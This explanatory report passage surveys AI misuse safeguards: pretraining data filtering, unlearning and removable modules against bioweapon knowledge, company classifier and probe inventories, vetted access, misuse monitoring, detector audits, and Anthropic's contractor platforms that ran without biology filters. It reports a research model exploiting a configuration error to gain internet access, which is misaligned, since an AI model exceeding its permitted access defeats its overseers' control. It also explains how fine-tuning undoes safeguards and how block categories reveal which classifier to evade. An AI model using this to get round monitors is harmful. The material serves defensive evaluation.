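These methods can still help a provider that keeps the weights, because it controls any further training. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for this case. If a provider lets customers fine-tune a model, it can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before the customer uses the model. It can also offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved virologists or security professionals.

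### Keeping hazardous text out of training

Later training can't uncover something a model never learned. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on data that included text on dual-use biology and some on data without it. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

Another language model compiled a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents. The strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of them, about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase. The weaker filter differed only in the final phase of training, where it passed such documents to a small text classifier that decided which to remove. It removed 5.0% of that phase's documents, compared with 9.4% for the strong filter. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and the team found no loss of ability outside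 biology.

Filtering and circuit breakers performed about equally well before any fine-tuning. Circuit breakers were slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The second format is probably the better test, since always choosing the longest option answers 46% of the original biology questions correctly.

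The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times longer than models with existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise their biology scores.

This is still a low barrier in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily train for longer, and suggest that good training text may be harder to get than computing time. They cite the more than $200,000 spent on the WMDP datasets and questions. But *The WMDP Benchmark* gives that figure as the cost of writing the questions. Its biology text came from papers on PubMed, a public database, so the text alone may cost an attacker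 much less. An attacker would find it harder to replace instructions that nobody has published.

Filtering also fails when the user provides the information. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer by reading the abstract of a biology paper. Filtered models did well on these when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breakers prevented this, and combining them with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but no combination held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given the text. An agent with a search tool could find such text itself. A person who can search for the same text arguably gains less from the model, although it may still help them understand what they find.

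Filtering also doesn't work equally well for every kind of harm. In studies, removing toxic text from training sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for dispositions such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. They also added false biology to the training text but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

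### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every training document with a small classifier, removed those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents. Accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose.

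Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it measures from the 25% expected from guessing:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

The unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, so the result is weak evidence about models that answer more than 80% of such questions correctly. The researchers left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

They also found that a classifier's test score didn't reliably predict how well it would work as a filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules, was the best of their classifiers at recognising synthetic harmful documents. But when they used it as a second check after the small classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained without filtering. The researchers suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the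 synthetic ones.

Mistakenly removing training data is less visible than mistakenly blocking a prompt, because users see no refusal even though they all get a model trained on less data. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* proposes limiting this loss by removing individual tokens from a document instead of the whole document. In a test by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, models with 1.8 billion weights needed about 7,000 times as much computing to learn the targeted medical knowledge but kept related abilities.

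### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A model trained on filtered data can't help legitimate virologists either. Several newer methods let the model learn hazardous material, but only in weights that the developer can later remove.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested this on a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, they temporarily set the reserved weights to zero, so the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles could change any weight. After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero, a direct edit that training had prepared the model for.

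This method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights specialise in biology, even unlabelled biology text mostly changes those weights. In a smaller test that aimed to remove Spanish, 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled. An ordinary filter would have let the model learn from all of them, but with this method the final model had learned only as much Spanish as about 965,000 tokens would normally teach, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

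Shilov and colleagues needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to restore the model's biology knowledge to its original level, the same as for a strictly filtered model and seven times as many as for RMU. Those steps contained 92 million biology tokens, compared with about 137 million in the original training data, so the model had to relearn much of the subject almost from the beginning. The method needed 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. The models were tiny by current standards, and Wikipedia biology is only a stand-in for weapons knowledge.

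Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models of up to 5 billion weights. Each layer has a core and a set of small modules, for example for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. With $E_1$ as the core and the others as modules, the layer computes

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{out}} = E_1(\mathbf{h}_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(\mathbf{h}_{\text{in}}), \qquad m_i \in \{0,1\}$$

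A provider sets $m_i$ to 1 for users it trusts with subject $i$ and to 0 for everyone else, so one training run can replace five separately filtered models. Switching off a module worked almost as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the effect grew with model size. The removed abilities were about as hard to restore by fine-tuning as in filtered models, but this test used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used.

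Both methods require training from scratch. REX, which Jin and colleagues propose, works on a finished model if it is a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts and a router that picks a few for each token. REX adds eight experts per layer, copied from those used most heavily for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. Further training then directs hazardous material into the new experts and teaches the old ones to work without them. Before release, the developer deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

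On Qwen3.5, REX lowered the biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. The score rose to only 42.8% after the same further training that brought the RMU model back up to 78.3%. But the test favours REX. Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before this training and deleted them afterwards, so those experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that resurfaced. This shows that a developer can keep improving its own model without restoring the knowledge in the public version. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't get those experts, and the test doesn't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore the knowledge in that version.

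How much REX relies on RMU also matters. On Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%. That model also had the largest rebound, to 55.0%. The paper's abstract reports that general knowledge on Qwen3.5 changed by less than 3 points, but this counts only the deletion. Measured from the original model, the score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with much of the loss in biology and health.

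### Who holds the weights

Filters, probes and steering run in the provider's software, so people who download a model's weights, such as Kimi K3's, don't get them. Only changes to the weights and choices about training data stay with the model, and a downloader can try to reverse those without anyone watching. *Deep Ignorance*, the research group EleutherAI's blog post on the filtering study, argues that suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only when users must go through an interface the developer monitors.

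A customer of a fine-tuning service is in an intermediate position. The customer chooses the training examples, but the provider runs the training, keeps the weights and can still screen every request.

| Control | Chat access | Provider's fine-tuning service | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filters and output classifiers | Work unless an attacker finds a wording that gets through | Still work, and can also screen the training examples | Absent |
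| Probes and steering | Work within the limits described earlier | Still run, but need retesting because training changes activations | Absent |
| Refusal training | Vulnerable to jailbreaks | Further training can weaken it | Present, but easy to train away |
| Circuit breakers and RMU | Make jailbreaks harder | Further training can undo them, but the provider can reapply them | Present, but even ordinary fine-tuning can undo them |
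| Filtered data or deleted modules | Knowledge is missing unless the user supplies it | New examples can teach it, if the provider accepts them | Most durable, but enough suitable training can restore it |

Live controls on a hosted model are easy to change. Anthropic replaced a Fable classifier within weeks of a reported bypass, whereas a developer that discovers a gap in its data filter has to train a new model or resort to unlearning. After an open release, the developer can't recall the copies. Filtering can still be worthwhile for a hosted model because a jailbreak that gets past every classifier can't extract knowledge the model lacks. If determined fine-tuning fails to produce dangerous help, that is also stronger evidence of safety than a model's refusals.

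### What developers say about released models

In documentation quoted by Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data of its August 2025 open-weight model for harmful content, particularly hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The article also reports signs of filtering in GPT-4o, a closed model. As mentioned earlier, OpenAI also screened the training data for GPT-5.

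Developers have published far less about how well this works. *Deep Ignorance* found that several had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the paper, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about training. A remark in the forum thread *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* notes that developers of open models have published little on the subject.

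Released products that a provider says have undergone unlearning are harder to find. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists targeted unlearning alongside data filtering as a way to limit what models can do, but the list doesn't show which companies use these methods. GovAI's list of current safeguards includes post-training techniques, a broad category that includes refusal training, so a company that reports using them may not have removed any knowledge.

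## Which safeguards do the main companies say they run?

Anthropic and OpenAI say they run safeguards that can block harmful exchanges, and both are adding monitoring to detect misuse across many requests. Google has deployed probes in Gemini. Some of these descriptions cover models that the companies have since replaced.

### An inventory as of early December 2026

In the table, "stated" means the company says it uses the control on a public model. "Stated in part" means it describes the control only in general terms, for an older model, or in another setting. A dash means the documents used here do not show whether the company uses the control, which is not evidence that it lacks the control.

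| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Stated for Fable 5: Anthropic, August 2026 | Stated in part: in detail for GPT-5 in 2025, then as "blocking safeguards" by OpenAI, November 2026 | – |
| Output classifier | Stated for Fable 5: Anthropic, August 2026 | Stated in part: same documents | – |
| Probe | Stated in part: scored live traffic without acting on it, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Stated in part: monitoring of OpenAI's own models, August 2026 | Stated for Gemini: Kramár and colleagues, 2026 |
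| Steering | Stated in part: a possible method in June 2026, withdrawn within days | – | – |
| Weight-level change | Stated in part: safety training, Sharma and colleagues, 2025 | Stated in part: training that discourages unsafe behaviour, August 2026 | – |

The table leaves out Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi), but their omission is not evidence of which controls they run.

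Google's statement about probes is the clearest of the three. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, but their paper predates Gemini 4. Anthropic calls the classifiers on Fable 5 "smaller, automated AI systems", which could describe text classifiers alone or a cascade that starts with a probe. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the current public model also has cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

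OpenAI has described in some detail how it uses probes to monitor its own models during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a system that the company expanded after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Activation classifiers, another name for probes, score every token the model generates and escalate suspicious activity to automated investigators. These use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

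OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert involves a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flags it.

The company estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Probes add almost no computing, so the investigators probably account for nearly all of that 20%. If an investigator uses as much computing per token as the model it monitors, the system rereads the equivalent of a fifth of all activity. Anthropic's cascade for weapons questions sent only 5.5% of traffic to its second stage. An investigator checking for a model's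 own misconduct has to follow long sequences of actions, which may explain part of the difference.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses with tools. The article doesn't specify whether the monitoring of customers uses probes. It also describes a faster way to stop research models, a system called Control Room that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The most capable research models also halt if Control Room becomes unavailable, a design that would take a public service offline whenever its safeguard went down.

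OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access.

The August 2026 survey of safeguards by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and others, published by GovAI, maps five current practices. Steering is not among them, which fits the inventory. But the survey is only a partial check, because it treats monitoring as a single category that could cover a text classifier, a probe or both. It also gives access control the same standing as monitoring. Recent releases suggest that this is right, because Anthropic and OpenAI now decide what a user can get from their strongest models partly by who the user is.

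### From a biology question to a weaker model

Anthropic has described its biology safeguards for Fable 5 in enough detail to trace how they handle a request. The company starts with a constitution, a set of written rules like those it used for its 2025 classifiers. The rules divide biology content into clearly harmful, dual-use and clearly benign. Anthropic may also block content in the safety margin, which lies between dual-use and clearly benign.

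Dual-use is the difficult category because the same work can serve medicine or an attack. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug developer and a poisoner could use the same words to ask for help isolating such a component.

When a user sends a biology request to Fable 5, classifiers check whether the request asks for restricted work and whether the model is producing harmful output. If a classifier fires, the system sends the request to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in June and Claude Opus 5 by August. The user sees that the switch has happened. A vaccine researcher might therefore still get a useful explanation, but from a model without the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Fable.

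The main API still blocks flagged requests by default and returns the category of the reason. It has handled requests about frontier model development this way since June, when Anthropic dropped the hidden limits. The category lets a developer distinguish a safety block from a technical fault, count blocks by subject and decide what the product should do next. An attacker can also use it to identify which classifier to work around.

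Fallback depends on the second model being less dangerous than the first, and new releases keep making both more capable. The benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show how quickly an ordinary model can catch up with a restricted one. Mythos 5.1 was a restricted model in September. By November, Claude Opus 5.5, from the company's ordinary product line, outscored it on all three cybersecurity and protein-design tests when Anthropic switched off the safeguards on Opus. In rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, for example, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% and Mythos 5.1 78.3%. A provider that used Opus 5.5 as a fallback would need to guard it too. Anthropic does have safeguards on Opus 5.5, and lets approved security teams apply for access to the abilities those safeguards restrict.

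### The burden on legitimate users

Anthropic has tightened and loosened Fable's safeguards several times since June. At launch, the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. It argues that it would otherwise have had to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Few sessions involved a fallback, but a biologist would probably have encountered one in most working sessions.

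Anthropic next tightened Fable's safeguards when the model returned on 1 July after the US export controls. It added the new cybersecurity classifier that caused more false alarms in routine coding. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the classifier blocks the bypass that had prompted the export controls.

In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The change cut biology fallbacks by 85%, mostly helping clinicians and people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, so Fable remained unusable for professional biology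 research and drug development.

The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, including those Anthropic intended. Suppose that 100 biology fallbacks before the change included 10 on dual-use work that Anthropic meant to block. If the new classifier still catches those 10, only 5 of the 15 remaining fallbacks are mistakes, so mistakes have fallen from 90 to 5, or by 94%. A toxicologist whose requests were all among the 10 would see no reduction.

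Anthropic's definition of a false positive also excludes that toxicologist. The company counts a block as a false positive when the content is outside the scope of its rules, and those rules cover dual-use research. If the classifier blocks a legitimate scientist's dual-use request, Anthropic therefore counts the block as a correct detection. The published false-positive rate could be zero even if the classifier blocked every such request.

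The benchmark page reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, while Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The two are the same model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. But such a gap is a poor measure of how often safeguards intervene. On the command-line tasks in June, refusals in about a fifth of trials lowered Fable 5's score by only a few points, because the fallback model could do many of the tasks.

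Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model may mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse. OpenAI has not given a rate for these errors. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines this as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later with the model's release, OpenAI says it significantly strengthened its protections in response.

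Any such figure also goes out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test that put harmless academic questions to Fable 5 and used Opus 4.8 as a control, warns that its rates describe the classifier only at the time of testing. The classifier runs on Anthropic's servers, and the company can retune it without changing the model.

### Access for people the company has checked

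Both companies offer a more permissive service to people they have vetted, because the text of a request often doesn't show who is asking or why. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same weights and price, but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. Security teams can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and biomedical researchers through its Life Sciences Verification Program. The programmes also cover some ordinary Claude models, for which Anthropic relaxes the safeguards on the relevant subject.

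Access has widened since June, when only a few partners had access to Mythos 5. The verification programmes take applications, but Anthropic still decides whom to approve. The company also offers these programmes as a route for the professional biologists whom the August update left out.

OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber. In a plan for national cyber defence, OpenAI describes it as giving legitimate experts tiered access to more capable and more permissive models. The company planned to release Astra broadly but limit its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

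Vetting users means a classifier doesn't have to infer a person's purpose from an ambiguous question, which it can't do. But an approved person may misuse the access, and an outsider may steal an approved person's credentials. Business customers have already had credentials stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen or misappropriated credentials. The company says such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, which requires keeping a record of the traffic.

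### Why one request at a time is not enough

A real-time classifier evaluates the current exchange, but an attacker can split the work into pieces that look like ordinary programming or administration and spread them over several sessions and accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

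Weak evidence can become strong when a detector adds it up. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that a certain kind of ambiguous request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. If the requests are independent evidence, the odds that a user who has made $n$ of them is an attacker are about

$$\frac{2^{n}}{100{,}000}$$

After one request, the probability is 0.002%, which is far too low to justify blocking it. After ten requests it is about 1%, and after twenty about 91%. Real requests are far from independent, since a security engineer, for example, asks security questions all day. A real system would therefore need many more requests or better evidence. A provider that deletes each exchange after checking it can't do this calculation.

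Anthropic therefore began requiring 30-day data retention with Fable 5. This created a problem for banks, hospitals, law firms and other customers that had been using Claude under zero data retention, where the provider keeps no prompts or answers. Some work under rules that limit who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety. Others would have had to add Anthropic to their list of companies that hold sensitive data, tell their own customers and change their contracts.

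### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which entered public beta in November 2026, Anthropic leaves the record with the customer. More than 100 customers, including several of the largest US banks, helped design EFS.

Prompts and Claude's answers are stored in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer can encrypt them with its own keys, set who may read them and log each access. Once the data has moved there, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy. Anthropic's automated systems then analyse a rolling window of this traffic for patterns that suggest stolen credentials, an agent exceeding what its user intended, or attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons.

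If the system finds such a pattern, it creates an alert that Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the alert from storage or through an API, can feed it into their existing security alert software, and looks up the underlying conversations in the customer's own records. Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers can't review the conversations, and that Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers.

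EFS is an extra layer, and customers can choose its storage, encryption keys and fully automated review separately. Anthropic says none of these options changes how the model behaves. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services, Amazon and Google operate the safeguards for Anthropic's models, and the data stays within their respective systems. Support for Microsoft Foundry is due later.

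The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim, for example when someone has stolen an employee's credentials or an agent has broken into an internal database. The customer then has a strong reason to act on the alert, and its staff know what normal activity looks like. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, because the alert goes to the organisation under suspicion. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting EFS to eligible organisations, but it gives up the human review that would let it check for misuse. In the child-abuse case that self-assessment uncovered, by contrast, Anthropic could itself report the customer.

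The ban on using the data for training also makes it harder to improve classifiers, because Anthropic won't be able to learn from the conversations that got past a classifier if EFS customers keep them.

Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, and it made a similar exception on Mythos 5.2 for some members of the Cyber Verification Program. A few vetted organisations could therefore use the company's most capable model for cyberattack research without Anthropic retaining the records it considers necessary for detecting sophisticated misuse.

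### OpenAI's version

OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026 and began testing it with eligible business and API customers. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) describes automated systems that compare related interactions and produce a narrowly defined signal about the type of activity. They look for repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts and misuse that emerges gradually. The data can stay on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys the customer controls. In both cases, OpenAI's staff see the signal but not the conversations, unless the customer shares them for an investigation or an appeal.

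Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said at the time that Anthropic wanted to keep enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. EFS has since moved Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position.

Gogia also pointed out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, and considered the design feasible but hard to verify. An alert with no text attached gives the customer little more than a reason to search its own logs. If the customer hasn't kept good records, nobody can establish afterwards whether the alert was right. Gogia said zero data retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer.

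## Can an outsider tell whether a safeguard is switched on and working?

When a provider says it runs a classifier, an outsider has to check whether the classifier runs on all the traffic it should and whether it responds to harm. Both checks depend on records, and the controls differ greatly in the records they produce.

### What each control leaves behind

Of these safeguards, a text classifier leaves the most evidence for an auditor to check. If the provider keeps the exchange, the score and the classifier version, an auditor can read the same text, run the classifier again and see whether the scores match. The auditor can also change a few words and see how the score moves. But a re-run shows only what the classifier would have decided, so the auditor also needs a record from the time of the exchange to know that the classifier was running.

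A probe also leaves a score, but an auditor can reproduce it only with the exact model whose activations the probe read. Storing the activations instead is impractical. Kimi K3 computes about 667,000 numbers per token, or 1.3 megabytes at two bytes each. A 10,000-token conversation would take up 13 gigabytes, while its text fits in about 40 kilobytes. Once a provider deletes an old model, nobody can check its probe scores.

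Steering changes the answer without marking it, so unless the provider logs the edit, only the text remains. Someone with white-box access can still test for steering afterwards by comparing how probable the recorded answer is with and without it. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the logarithm of that ratio is

$$\log R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{p_{\text{steered}}(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{p_{\text{plain}}(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

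If steering makes each token about 5% more probable on average, the average term is 0.05 and a 200-token answer gives $\log R = 10$, so the whole answer is about 22,000 times as probable with steering as without it. But this test requires the model's weights and the steering vector. Users who had only chat access to Fable 5 might have needed hundreds of attempts to detect the hidden limits Anthropic announced in June.

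Changing a model's weights produces a different model file. An auditor with access to the servers can compare hashes to confirm that the file in use is the one testers examined. The hash doesn't show what the change does, and there is no record for each request because the change applies to every request.

| Control | What can remain afterwards | What an auditor needs to check one answer |
|---|---|---|
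| Input filter or output classifier | Text, score and decision | The text and the same classifier version |
| Probe | Text and score | The text, the probe and the exact model it reads |
| Steering | Altered text, plus a log entry if the provider writes one | The text, the model and the steering settings |
| Weight-level change | A different model file | The text and both versions of the model |

### What detectors respond to

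Even a complete log of scores doesn't show what the detector responded to. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026) audited detectors that companies use to check text against written rules on data protection, healthcare, finance and platform content. The detectors included activation probes and guard models, which are text classifiers that developers release for others to use.

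The main test changed the rule but kept the case the same. Suppose a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400. A guard model correctly flags this, but it also flags the same case when the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. For every guard model and probe in the audit, deleting, shuffling or substituting the rules left accuracy unchanged. Sadhu and colleagues call this rule blindness.

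Some guard models, such as Llama Guard 3, have a fixed list of harm categories and never receive the rule, so their result shows only that they are unsuited to this task. Latent Policy Guard does receive the rule, which makes its result more troubling. It correctly identified the position of the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers swapped that clause for a permissive one. An auditor seeing the correct citation could easily conclude that the guard had applied the rule.

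The team also built a test that pairs each of two rules with each of two cases, so that neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the right answer. A made-up example shows the design.

| | Data deleted after 30 days | Data deleted after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | Complies | Violates |
| Rule: keep for at least a year | Violates | Complies |

A detector that ignores the rule must give the same verdict to both entries in a column, so it gets exactly half of them right. All the fast detectors showed rule blindness on the team's version of this test, but a model that reasoned step by step did not.

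If the detectors don't follow the rule, they may be responding to wrongdoing in general or just to vocabulary. The audit found evidence of both. The team built a probe from the difference in average activations between compliant and violating texts. They calibrated it on ten datasets at a time, tested it on an eleventh, and compared it with a model that only counts words. The table gives AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

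| Dataset left out of calibration | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance cases | 0.783 | 0.523 |
| Toxic chat messages | 0.706 | 0.674 |
| Finance questions | 0.737 | 0.836 |
| Law questions | 0.549 | 0.865 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.728 | 0.728 |

The probe clearly detected something beyond vocabulary in the compliance cases, but it scored close to chance on the law questions, where the word-counting model did well. Four of seven public compliance benchmarks were so easy to solve from vocabulary that a high score on them is weak evidence that a detector has learned a rule. On one of them, the word-counting model scored 0.982 and the probe 0.784.

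A detector with a good AUROC can also perform poorly if its threshold is badly placed. The guard model Qwen3Guard ranked compliance cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but its F1 score at its original threshold was only 0.158. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector catches most violations and most of its flags are correct.) Resetting the threshold using ten pairs of examples raised the F1 score to 0.804. An auditor therefore has to test a detector at the threshold the provider uses.

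Auditors can make mistakes too. For an earlier draft, Sadhu and colleagues gave several guard models the cases as user prompts instead of as answers to judge, which understated one model's AUROC by 0.09.

These results don't transfer directly to the classifiers that guard against weapons misuse. Most of the probe tests used a model with about a billion weights, and the probe needed ten labelled pairs per dataset, far fewer examples than Google or Anthropic used. Anthropic's classifiers also learn their rules during training, so there is no rule in the prompt to swap. But the audit shows that a published constitution is weak evidence of what a classifier trained on it will do. A better test would use pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that use nearly all the same words. Many probes would probably do badly on it, because Tsatsos found that they often flagged harmless prompts that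 sounded harmful.

### Eleven months without a biology filter

A detector can pass every such test and offer no protection if the provider doesn't run it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the company had not been running its bioweapon filters on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap in detail.

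In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block biological weapons content, but until April 2026 those classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the contractor platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate fixed answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the apparently less capable threat actors that the report calls CB-1.

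The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so traffic that should have raised an alarm never reached a reviewer. Anyone checking the number of blocks on these platforms would have seen zero, the same as on a platform where nobody had asked anything dangerous.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

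The review is reassuring about the 62 transcripts that staff read in full, but weaker on the red-teaming group. If 34 of those 378 transcripts had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. This group matters because, according to a footnote in the report, a threat actor could probably have got a job at a vendor before April 2026, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. Requests for dangerous biology are normal in that job, so it would be hard to infer a person's intentions from a transcript. The scan covered what people wrote, so it may have missed exchanges where the harm was apparent only from Claude's answer.

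A second failure affected the same platforms. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The access path stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without biology classifiers in blocking mode. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors didn't take model weights or reach customer data.

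Anthropic's first *Risk Report*, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, missed it. According to the August report, the earlier one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It also concludes there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

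The gap doesn't make Anthropic's test results wrong. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on its newest classifier system, and that figure describes the path they attacked. Contractors sent about 670 times as many exchanges down a path with no classifier at all. If $c$ is the share of harmful exchanges that pass through a detector and $d$ is the share of those it catches, the share caught overall is

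$$\text{overall detection} = c \times d$$

If a detector checks 90% of harmful exchanges ($c$) and catches 99% of those it checks ($d$), it catches 89% of all harmful exchanges. Raising $d$ to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point. $c$ can also fall, because attackers who learn of an unguarded path will use it.

Red-teaming measures $d$. Measuring $c$ requires a list of every route to the model and a count of the requests on each one. If the servers answered 133 million requests that have no classifier score, the number of requests answered won't match the number scored, and nobody has to read a conversation to see this. A provider could also regularly send a test prompt through every route, using one that the classifier is known to block. An outsider can do this only on routes open to the public, and the contractor platforms were not open to the public.

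According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed the failures partly to prompt other developers to look for similar gaps, and no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have better coverage, may not have looked for gaps, or may have found some and not disclosed them.

### Safeguards switched off on purpose

Developers also deliberately run models without safeguards. OpenAI (2026) explains that some cybersecurity tests use lowered safeguards to measure a model's underlying capability. This is reasonable, because testing hacking ability requires asking the model to hack, and a working classifier would end the test. But it means that the most capable models run with the fewest restrictions where outsiders can't see them.

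Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that for models inside the companies, "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Chan thought this may have contributed to some of the year's incidents, and that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how the models are used.

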